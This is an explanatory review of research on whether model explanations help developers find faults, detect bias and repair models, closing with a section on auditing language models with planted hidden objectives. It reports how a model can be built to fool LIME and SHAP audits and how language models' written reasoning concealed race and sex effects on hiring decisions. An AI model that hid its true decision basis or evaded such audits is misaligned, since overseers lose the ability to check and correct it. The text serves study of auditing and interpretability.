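| Masking (which words the model may use) | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 3.75 | 4.11 |
| Positions of words | 4 of 9 | 10 of 12 | 2.78 | 3.75 |
| Cache (stored results from earlier words) | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 | 3.50 | 4.11 |
| Wrong kind of attention in some layers | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 | 3.33 | 4.08 |
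| All four | 24 of 42 (57.1%) | 35 of 42 (83.3%) | 3.38 | 4.00 |

This is a large improvement, even though the tool identified the right cause only for the masking fault. It identified the right component every time, which was apparently enough to help people choose a repair.

The choice of faults favoured the tool, though. Jahan and colleagues had reproduced 11 real faults. The tool detected eight of them and assigned each to the right component, and all four faults in the study came from those eight. No participant saw the tool miss a fault or identify the wrong component, so the study does not show how often the tool's errors would mislead people. Participants also chose repairs for written scenarios rather than finding or fixing faults in a running model.

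The diagnosis identifies a component that is behaving abnormally. It does not explain how the model turns an input into an output, as heat maps and additive models are meant to. The supporting measurements explain only why the tool chose that cause. Since participants saw the diagnosis and the measurements together, the improvement may have come entirely from the diagnosis. The study is good evidence for automated fault-finding, but provides little evidence about whether explaining a model's predictions helps developers.

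The results also show that confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. With the tool's help, confidence rose by 0.75 points for the attention fault, although a third of the people who had help still chose the wrong repair. For the masking fault, everyone who had help chose the right repair, but confidence rose by only 0.36 points. Developers may have good reason to feel surer after using a tool, but the increase in their confidence doesn't measure how much the tool helped.

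### How long a repair takes

Finding a fault is only part of the work. A developer forms an idea about the cause, changes something, retrains the model and tests it again, often several times. The total time is roughly

number of rounds × (time to form an idea + time to retrain and test)

Suppose a developer needs four rounds to repair a model, and each round takes one hour to form an idea and eight hours to retrain and test, for a total of 36 hours. If studying explanations adds two hours to each round but halves the number of rounds, the repair takes 22 hours. If the explanations are misleading and the developer still needs four rounds, it takes 44. An explanation that slows a developer down at first can therefore save time overall. A misleading chart can lead to days of wasted work, even if it takes only seconds to read.

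There is hardly any evidence on whether explanations help developers find more faults or find them faster in real development. None of these studies followed teams working on their own models and compared how long they took to get from a faulty version to a repaired one with and without explanations. Kaur and colleagues timed a single exercise in 2024. Jahan and colleagues asked participants how long they had taken, but report no comparison of the times and treat such answers only as estimates of effort. The CheckList study set a fixed time limit, but it tested no explanation tool.

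The remaining evidence is mostly opinion. Some of the practitioners who examined the bird classifier expected interactive explanations to speed up their work, and one said a good enough tool would "definitely help". They also said the lists of features took time to learn, and several wanted software to pick out the suspicious explanations.

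## Do explanations reveal unfair treatment of groups?

A developer checking whether a model is unfair may want to know whether it uses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, or whether its errors and decisions differ between groups. Feature attribution seems suited to detecting whether the model uses the attribute, because it gives every feature a score. But a model can treat racial groups very differently even if it doesn't use race.

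Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, half from white applicants and half from Black applicants. Each applicant lives in one of two postcodes, north or south, and the bank's model approves everyone from the north and rejects everyone from the south.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| North (approved) | 400 | 100 |
| South (rejected) | 100 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

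SHAP would correctly give race a score of zero, and changing the race on an application would never change the decision. Yet the model approves white applicants four times as often as Black applicants. If 70% of the people in each cell of the table would repay, the model rejects 280 Black applicants and 70 white applicants who would have repaid.

A common measure of this inequality, the demographic parity ratio, divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's. Here the ratio is 20/80 = 0.25. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023).

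SHAP can give race a substantial score even when both groups have the same approval rate. This would happen if the model also approved 300 of the Black applicants from the south because of their race, making the approval rate 80% for both groups.

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023) and found that some treat a low score for a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal approval rates. Deck and colleagues argue that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equality between groups. Other features may carry the same information, as the postcode does here, and LIME and SHAP do not account for such correlations. Using a protected attribute can even make a model fairer, for example if an admission test predicts college success differently for students who could afford to retake it.

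### Doctors, nurses and hairstyles

Explanations have helped people find bias when the relevant feature was visible. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the heat-map method of that name, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set.

The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The training data had the same bias, as 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures in each class the same. The retrained network was 90% accurate, and its heat maps highlighted features such as white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

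The 90% comes from what the researchers call a more balanced test set, so it may not be directly comparable with the 82%. The low test score had revealed a problem before anyone looked at a heat map, and sorting the mistakes by sex would probably have shown what kind of problem it was. The heat maps added a possible cause, which the researchers could check by counting pictures.

Heat maps are less reliable for measuring how biased a model is. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) used a similar doctor-and-nurse task and treated a focus on the face or head as a sign of bias. It compared three measures based on heat maps with the actual difference in accuracy between groups. One measure greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased model when the heat maps were imperfect.

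Results for text are also mixed. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that feature attribution effectively identified biased predictions in hate speech detection, and did so better than asking a language model to judge them. But it was not reliable for choosing the fairer model, a decision developers often face before release.

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) adapted the idea to language models that users can access only through a company's interface. Their software replaces each word of a prompt with similar words and measures how much the answers change. It collects many answers for each version of the prompt, because a language model's answers also vary by chance. In one request for legal advice, the answers depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. This is a good reason to investigate,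 but it does not show that people with certain names get worse advice.

### Models that look harmless

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods rely on altered inputs, which often look unlike any real case. The developer can therefore build a model that detects these inputs and discriminates only when the input looks like a real person's data.

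The researchers showed this with models that based their decisions only on race or sex, using data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. For the defendants, the simplest disguise removed race as the top-ranked feature in all of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's.

The disguise changes only the explanations. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real cases as the undisguised ones. They labelled every Black defendant high-risk and nobody else. Anyone who compared the decisions by race would have seen this immediately.

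In *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) got misleading results from six attribution methods at once, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They retrained networks to be less sensitive to small changes in a protected attribute, which made the attribute appear unimportant. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on three datasets and by 4 to 6 on a fourth. Retraining affected fairness unpredictably, making some models less fair and others fairer. The retrained models still seemed to use the attribute, because they were more accurate than models that had no access to it.

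Developers who check their own models don't need to worry about someone deliberately hiding unfairness, though a bank that buys a model from another company might. But an honest developer could hide unfairness by accident. Deck and colleagues describe repair methods that train a model to reduce a protected attribute's SHAP score. Dimanov and colleagues' results suggest that the score could fall without the model becoming fairer.

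Explanations can also fail without any interference, as the impossibility theorem for SHAP and similar methods shows, and they may fail more often for some groups than for others. Hartvigsen, Rudzicz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2022) studied methods that explain a black-box model by imitating it with a simpler one. On real data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the justice system, the simpler models were significantly more faithful to the black box for some protected groups than for others. An explanation that is accurate on average may therefore be wrong for the group a developer is worried about.

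### Noticing a bias and acting on it

Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice bias and make fairer decisions. Their 350 online participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, using predictions from a deliberately biased model. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay, a women-to-men ratio of 0.67.

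One version of the model used the applicant's gender. The other did not have access to gender but used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people notice unfairness when they listed gender, but not when they listed the university. In both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women, so their decisions became less equal. Their written reasons suggest that some had accepted the model's bias as a fact about the applicant. For example, one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

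Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. In the university version, they also told some people which universities were associated with women. Among people who saw the charts in that version, approvals became more equal after these disclosures. But people who had both charts and disclosures made no fairer decisions than people who had neither, although they were better at recognising the bias.

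These participants were not developers, and they were deciding about individual applicants rather than whether to release a model. Their decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition. The finding about noticing bias is more relevant to developers. A chart that accurately gives a university a large negative score will not alarm a developer who does not know that the university is a women's college.

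### Language models that screen job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for bias by changing the applicant's apparent race and sex instead of explaining the model. They gave language models résumés that differed only in details that signalled race and sex, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate.

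In simple versions of the task, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates when the details came from Meta.

| Models and prompt | Racial gap, percentage points |
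|---|---|
| Four open models, simple prompt | Below 2, or about 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, realistic prompt | 11 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, realistic prompt | 6 to 9 |

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but instructing them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The second test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected almost everyone.

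The models' written reasoning, which a developer might rely on as an explanation, did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that looks for such cases in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The software tests statistically which concepts affect a model's decisions, then removes those the model mentions in its reasoning.

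Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models to remove the bias. They used a separate, artificial set of decision scenarios to find the direction associated with each attribute.

1. Record the average activations for each of the two groups, such as people with typically Black and typically white names.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each activation normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
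3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the averages for the two groups lie at 1 and 5, b is 3. After the edit, every activation lies at 3 along this direction, whatever the candidate's race. The researchers made the edit at every layer and every word.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.5 points or less for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The edit also worked when the only sign of race in a résumé was membership in a college's alumni group. This is encouraging because feature attribution helped people least with proxies of this kind.

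But the researchers had already found the bias with the paired résumés, and used the internal direction only to repair it. The direction also didn't explain why the models favoured these groups. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the bias, but the bias remained when they removed that language. They also tested only two racial groups and two sexes, mostly without detailed job descriptions, so other biases might appear in real hiring.

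### Measuring outcomes by group

The most direct way to find unequal outcomes is to compare error or approval rates between groups. *A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models* (2019) cites an evaluation of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. Deck and colleagues note that some researchers consider explanations unnecessary for fairness audits. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warns that post hoc methods with only black-box access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair.

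Developers can compare outcomes between groups only if they know who belongs to which group, and often they do not. US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the real loan data that Goyal and colleagues used did not include it, and they had to invent the applicants' genders.

Developers also need enough people from each group in the test data. If a model approves about half of all applicants and the test data include 50 people from each of two groups, a 10-point gap in approval rates could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is also about 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 2 points.

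Finally, a developer may compare the wrong groups. For example, a model could treat women and men equally overall but disadvantage older women. *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (2022) proposes software that searches for the group a model disadvantages most and identifies the attributes that define that group. It argues that ordinary explanation methods explain why a model made a prediction but don't show whether the prediction was fair.

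Explanations of predictions are much more useful once a developer knows about a gap between groups. In the lending example, the approval rates show that the model disadvantages Black applicants but not how. SHAP would attribute the decisions to the postcode, and a table of where applicants live would show why the postcode matters. The developer could then swap the postcodes on the applications, which would reverse every decision and confirm the cause.

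The bank would still have to decide what to do. In this example the postcode does not predict repayment, so removing it would not make lending less accurate. If it did predict repayment, the bank would have to decide whether more accurate lending justified the gap, and it could not settle that from the approval rates or the explanation.

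## Does acting on an explanation make the model better?

A developer who finds a fault still has to fix it, and whether the fix counts as a success depends on what the developer measures. Suppose a developer retrains the X-ray model to ignore the hospital tag, and the new model is right about 80% of patients in every group. Worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 80%, and accuracy at a hospital without tags rises from 50% to 80%. Average accuracy on the old data falls from 90% to 80%, so a developer who measured only that would reject a good fix.

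The choice of baseline also matters, because further training can change a model in many ways. An improvement over the original model does not show that the explanation was responsible. The experiments that established the main repair methods date from 2016 to 2021 and used networks that are small by today's standards. Their accuracy figures are now mostly outdated, but developers still use the same kinds of repair.

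### Deleting words and hidden features

Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no training in machine learning to repair the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Each worker saw LIME's explanations for ten posts, each explanation showing up to ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed explanations of the new version to other workers. The first round produced ten classifiers, the second 50 and the third 250.

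The edited classifiers did better on average than the original on the web pages about religion, although the workers did not know those pages existed. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those words. Workers did better when the software chose a varied set of posts than when it chose posts at random.

That is fast, but every worker saw LIME's explanations. Workers given a list of the words most typical of each class instead might have crossed out "Posting" just as quickly.

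Deleting words is easy when each feature of the model is a word. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, applied the same idea to neural networks, which combine words into hidden features. Their networks turned each text into 30 such features, and a final layer weighed these to choose a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed which phrases activated each feature most, and the software displayed the phrases as a word cloud. Ten workers then said which class each cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used a feature, the researchers disabled it:

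p = softmax( (W ⊙ Q) f + b )

Here f contains the 30 features, W contains their weights, b is a constant for each class, and p is the resulting probabilities. Q is a grid of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry, so a column of zeros in Q disconnects one feature. The researchers then retrained only the final layer.

On the newsgroup data, the workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The original networks had learned to treat the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg, as signs of atheism.

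The results for gender bias were less consistent. One network classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. After the team disabled about 11 features based on the workers' votes, a measure of the difference in false positives between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But the same procedure increased bias in a detector of abusive language. Many of the detector's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers reasonably judged these features to be evidence of abuse.

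One person then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This lowered most of the bias measures, but F1 fell by 4% on the original dataset. People can therefore read an explanation correctly and still have no good way to repair the model, because a single hidden feature may combine a fault with something useful. Larger networks also have more features to review. BERT has 768 before its final layer, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected that reviewing them all would take a lot of human effort.

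### Penalising the wrong reasons

Another approach is to leave the features in place and train the model not to rely on them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- **Right answers.** In the first term, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class. The term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.
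- **Right reasons.** In the second term, A_nd is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's output responds to that pixel, so the term penalises sensitivity to the marked pixels only.
- **Small parameters.** The third term is a standard penalty on the size of the model's parameters θᵢ.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Suppose a simple two-class model gives the hospital tag a weight of 2 and estimates the probability of disease as 0.9. The derivative is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6, and its square adds 2.56λ₁ to the loss. At the same probability, a weight of 1 would add only 0.64λ₁, so training tends to shrink the weight.

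Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. Checking accuracy on held-back data, the usual way to set such constants, does not work here because that data contains the same shortcut, so a model that uses the shortcut will score well.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square gave away the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits.

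To use the penalty, somebody must know that the square is a fault and where it is in each image. A developer who knew this could instead paint over the squares before training. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people may mark images imprecisely, and deleting everything they mark could remove useful information.

Another version of the method needs no marks. It trains a model, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the pixels the first relied on most. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy. However, some of the later models went back to using the squares, and a person must still choose among models that may all do well on the available data.

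Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised whole regions instead of single pixels. Their method, CDEP, splits the output into the part contributed by a region S, called β, and everything else. The loss is then

prediction error + λ Σᵢ Σ_S | β(xᵢ, S) − target |

where the target is zero for a region the model should ignore. Because β includes the way pixels in the region work together, the method can act on patterns that no single pixel reveals.

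The main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did.

| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, images with patches discarded | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
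| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but discarding the images with patches achieved about half as much improvement. Someone has to notice the patches to do that, but they don't need an explanation method. The older penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits meant Rieger and colleagues had to train it in small batches and couldn't tune it fully. It did about as well as CDEP on the digits with grey squares.

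The data also contained no cancers with a patch beside them, which is the most dangerous case, so the scores in the table can't show whether CDEP would stop a model from dismissing a cancer because of a patch.

CDEP made larger gains on more artificial problems. In one test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were changed for testing. CDEP raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers acknowledge that converting the images to a single colour channel would easily solve this. In another test, they inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, and CDEP raised accuracy on normal reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. Idahl and colleagues object that people would probably notice these insertions by reading a few reviews, since the words make the sentences ungrammatical.

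Making a model rely more on a sensitive feature can sometimes make it fairer. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS data to give race and its interactions more importance. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the network wrongly marked as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network instead gave 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A developer who saw race in an explanation and deleted it would therefore have ended up with a less fair model than one who trained the network to use race more.

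### Changing the training data

Training does not encourage a model to use a shortcut that does not improve its results on the training data. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) tried to make shortcuts unhelpful by editing the training images. They studied an object detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people, but 41.2% in photographs without people.

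Their software, SPIRE, finds such patterns by hiding one kind of object and counting how often the prediction for another changes. Hiding the people changed the prediction for tennis rackets 63% of the time. SPIRE found 29 pairs of objects, out of about 2,700, where the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. In some of these pairs, one object made the detector less likely to report the other, as cats did with ties. A person can then decide which patterns are spurious.

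The method Plumb and colleagues use is closer to a behavioural test than to a heat map, despite the paper's title. They show a photograph whose heat map suggests that the detector does not rely on the person, yet the detector misses the racket when the person is removed.

To repair the model, SPIRE adds edited images until the two objects are unrelated. For a set of 200 images in which rackets and people usually appear together, the numbers change as follows.

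| Image contains | Original | After adding edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

Half of the images with people and half of those without now contain a racket, so the presence of a person no longer helps to predict a racket. But if the software covered people with grey boxes only in images with rackets, a grey box would become a perfect sign of a racket. SPIRE therefore tries to spread its edits evenly over images with and without the target object.

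The benefit varied greatly. The researchers measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. Repairing all 29 patterns at once raised it from 46.2 to 47.3 on data where the spurious objects gave no help, and from 38.9 to 41.3 on a separate collection of objects in unusual settings, but lowered it from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. Another model told runways from streets mostly by looking for aeroplanes. Repairing that model raised its score on balanced data from 48.9 to 83.2 and lowered its score on the original data from 95.0 to 92.8. Repair seems most worthwhile when a model relies mainly on one shortcut.

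Plumb and colleagues also returned to the skin lesions, using simple software to locate the coloured patches. Average precision on balanced data rose from 71.0 to 76.4. There were too few cancers with patches to test on, so they created some by editing images. The result comes closest to testing the dangerous case, a cancer with a patch, but it partly measures how well the model handles edited images.

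### Removing a direction inside the network

The Berlin group that found the source tag on the horse pictures later tried to fix such faults. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) clustered heat maps for ImageNet and found several suspicious features. Pictures of cartons often had a watermark in Chinese characters, and many pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, showed a mannequin's head.

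They proposed two repairs. One adds the suspicious feature to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that the feature no longer indicates a single class. The other requires no training. It uses a direction v in the model's activations that separates images with the feature from images without it, and moves the activations for every image to the same point along v, as if no image contained the feature. Karvonen and Marks later used the same operation on language models that screen job applicants. A sparse autoencoder can also supply v, since each of its features corresponds to a direction in the activations.

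To test the first repair, Anders and colleagues trained a control network for the same number of extra rounds on unedited pictures, which made it a better baseline than the original network. They then pasted the suspicious features onto all the test pictures. The repaired network did much better than the control when the pasted feature was the Chinese watermark or a jigsaw pattern. With the jigsaw pattern, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network's recovered to about 50%. With the mannequin's head, the repaired network did slightly better than the control.

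The repair made little or no difference for a logo on garbage trucks, a second watermark on cartons and the rounded edges of some pictures. These features hardly affected the control either. The heat maps had therefore highlighted some features that were not worth repairing. A developer could have learned this before the repair by pasting the features onto a few pictures.

The team also ran the extra training on activations instead of pictures, adding the direction v to represent the feature. The repaired networks did far better than the controls on all four features the team examined closely. But the test also added the feature using v, so a network could pass by ignoring v even if v did not match the real feature. Heat maps suggested this had happened with a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas.

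Removing v without further training is safe only if that direction carries no other useful information. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a related repair, which takes the part of the activations that represents a shortcut and subtracts its contribution from the prediction. That part also contained some legitimate evidence, especially evidence against the class, so the repair removes some useful information along with the shortcut.

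### How removing a spurious feature can do harm

Removing a spurious feature can lower a model's accuracy even when it leaves every legitimate feature untouched. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear models with more features than training examples.

A small version of their argument has two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂, and a true outcome of y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 1.5z₂, so it adds no information beyond z₁ and z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit this example, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

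- **Without s**, the model learns y = 2z₁.
- **With s**, it learns y = z₁ + s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

For a new example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, the true outcome is 4. The model without s predicts 2, and the model with s predicts 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The training example contained no information about z₂, and s partly made up for that. If s had been z₁ − 2z₂, the model with s would have predicted 0, and removing s would have helped. Whether removing s helps therefore depends on which cases the model is later used on, and checking that s and y are unrelated in the data is not enough to tell.

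The researchers found the same effect in neural networks. One network predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, and also received a label indicating whether they wore earrings. The table shows its accuracy with that label, without it, and after a further method called self-training.

| Group (share of test data) | With earrings label | Without label | Without label, self-training |
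|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings (52.0%) | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only (3.4%) | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only (28.8%) | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both (15.8%) | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the label slightly lowered average accuracy but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. Accuracy fell by 11 points for people who wore both. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters.

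In the team's test on abusive comments, removing words for identities, such as "gay", lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. On comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments but fell by 40 points for abusive ones. Some of the labels were biased, though, so part of the loss in accuracy may not be real.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. When the lipstick network lost a label for hair colour, it relied more on earrings, and its accuracy on people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Enouen and Galhotra's bird models similarly switched to new background concepts after people rejected the old ones.

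Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy. The original model labelled 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a new model without access to the earrings label learned from them. Khani and Liang also found that, on a dataset of paired digits, removing a feature reduced accuracy less as training data grew.

### Repairs that need no explanation

Developers can fix many shortcuts without explaining the model. They can reweight groups. In the hospital example, a developer could count each of the 50 diseased X-rays without a tag and the 50 healthy ones with a tag nine times. All four groups would then carry equal weight, so the tag would no longer predict disease. Developers can also keep most of the network and retrain only its last layer on balanced data. This takes little compute, and it can work if the network already computes useful features of the lungs alongside the tag.

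Plumb and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reweighting and similar methods did worse than editing data or adding penalties, and they left such methods out of their own comparison. They found that SPIRE worked better when they retrained only the final layer, so some strengths of the two approaches can be combined. Results for repair without explanations were more favorable in Enouen and Galhotra's 2025 experiments, where Learning from Failure, without human feedback, achieved at least about half the improvement of their own method.

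These comparisons suggest that an explanation helps most before the repair begins, by showing the developer which feature to act on. A developer who knows about the hospital tag can reweight the groups, erase the tag, discard images or add a penalty, and only the penalty uses an explanation method. In several of the penalty experiments, the researchers had planted the fault or already knew about it, so the results provide little evidence of how much the explanation itself helped. The newsgroup experiments are more informative because the workers had to pick out the bad words or features themselves, but nobody compared their repairs with those of people who had only ordinary tests.

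### Using explanations to find wasted capacity

Explanations can also suggest changes to a network's design. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presents a way to picture what the inner units of an image network respond to. The method keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels. At some steps the network keeps only the largest value in each small area, so the method records where that value came from.

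*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that applying this method to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, showed that only a few units were active. Zeiler and Fergus responded by making the filters (the small windows that scan the image) in the first two layers smaller and moving them in shorter steps, so that these layers kept more of the image's detail.

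In this case the designers got an idea from the pictures and could test it by training a new network. Better accuracy would support the new design but would not show that the pictures were necessary. Someone might have found the same design by training several networks with different filter sizes, so the pictures' main value would be reducing the number of attempts.

People can also use explanations to decide which features of a model to disable. In an early test of FIND, workers saw a word cloud for each of a network's 30 features and rated how well it matched the network's use of that feature. Disabling the ten lowest-rated features slightly improved a classifier of restaurant reviews, while disabling the ten highest-rated made it much worse. On product reviews, disabling the ten lowest-rated features made the classifier slightly worse. The ratings therefore identified the less useful third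 of the features fairly well.

Relevance scores could replace the human ratings. A developer would add up each unit's scores over many inputs and delete the units with the lowest totals. But simpler rules exist, such as deleting the units with the smallest weights, so relevance scores are worth computing only if they let the developer delete more units than those rules do for the same loss of accuracy. The simple comparison that Moumen and colleagues used to choose which layers to cut from a speech recogniser is already hard to beat.

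## Language models with planted faults: do internal tools help auditors?

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, whose faults show up as wrong labels. A large language model writes free text, so its fault may be a habit, such as flattering users or inventing citations on one subject. The habit may appear only in certain conversations, so a developer who wants to find it before release has to search across the range of text the model might write.

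To find out which tools help with this search, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and count how often an auditor who hasn't been told what it is finds it. In one such auditing game, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. It adds that people can't play again once they know the answer. Many newer experiments therefore use a language model as the auditor and repeat the game many times.

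Karvonen and colleagues describe the usual measure, uplift, which is how much better the auditor does with a tool than without it.

### What makes a comparison fair

A tool's uplift can be misleading if the auditor without the tool used a poor method. Suppose an auditor who only chats with a model finds its fault in 30% of attempts, and one who can also read its activations finds it in 50%. If better questioning alone would have found the fault in 60% of attempts, the 20-point gain is not a strong case for reading activations.

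Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. Their rule is to compare each white-box tool with a black-box method on the same budget, so that both auditors see the same questions and answers. They also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add:

largest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Y is the model's output on a new input X, and W is what the tool reports. D is the set of questions and answers the auditor already has, and V is any explanation the model has given. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what the auditor could work out from D, V and X. If W adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If V is already a full and true account of the model's rule, W adds no information, so the limit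 is zero however well the tool works.

### Three ways to read activations

The features of a sparse autoencoder form a fixed dictionary, and a person or another model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. If the dictionary has no feature for the fault, the tool can't show it.

Researchers train an activation oracle on activations paired with questions they can already answer. But given a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", the oracle may produce a plausible answer without using the activation.

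A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text, without needing a dictionary or a question. It uses two copies of the model, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the verbalizer and the reconstructor in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes the text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

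Training minimises the reconstruction loss

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where h is the activation, z is the text the verbalizer writes for it, AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces, and E is the average over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

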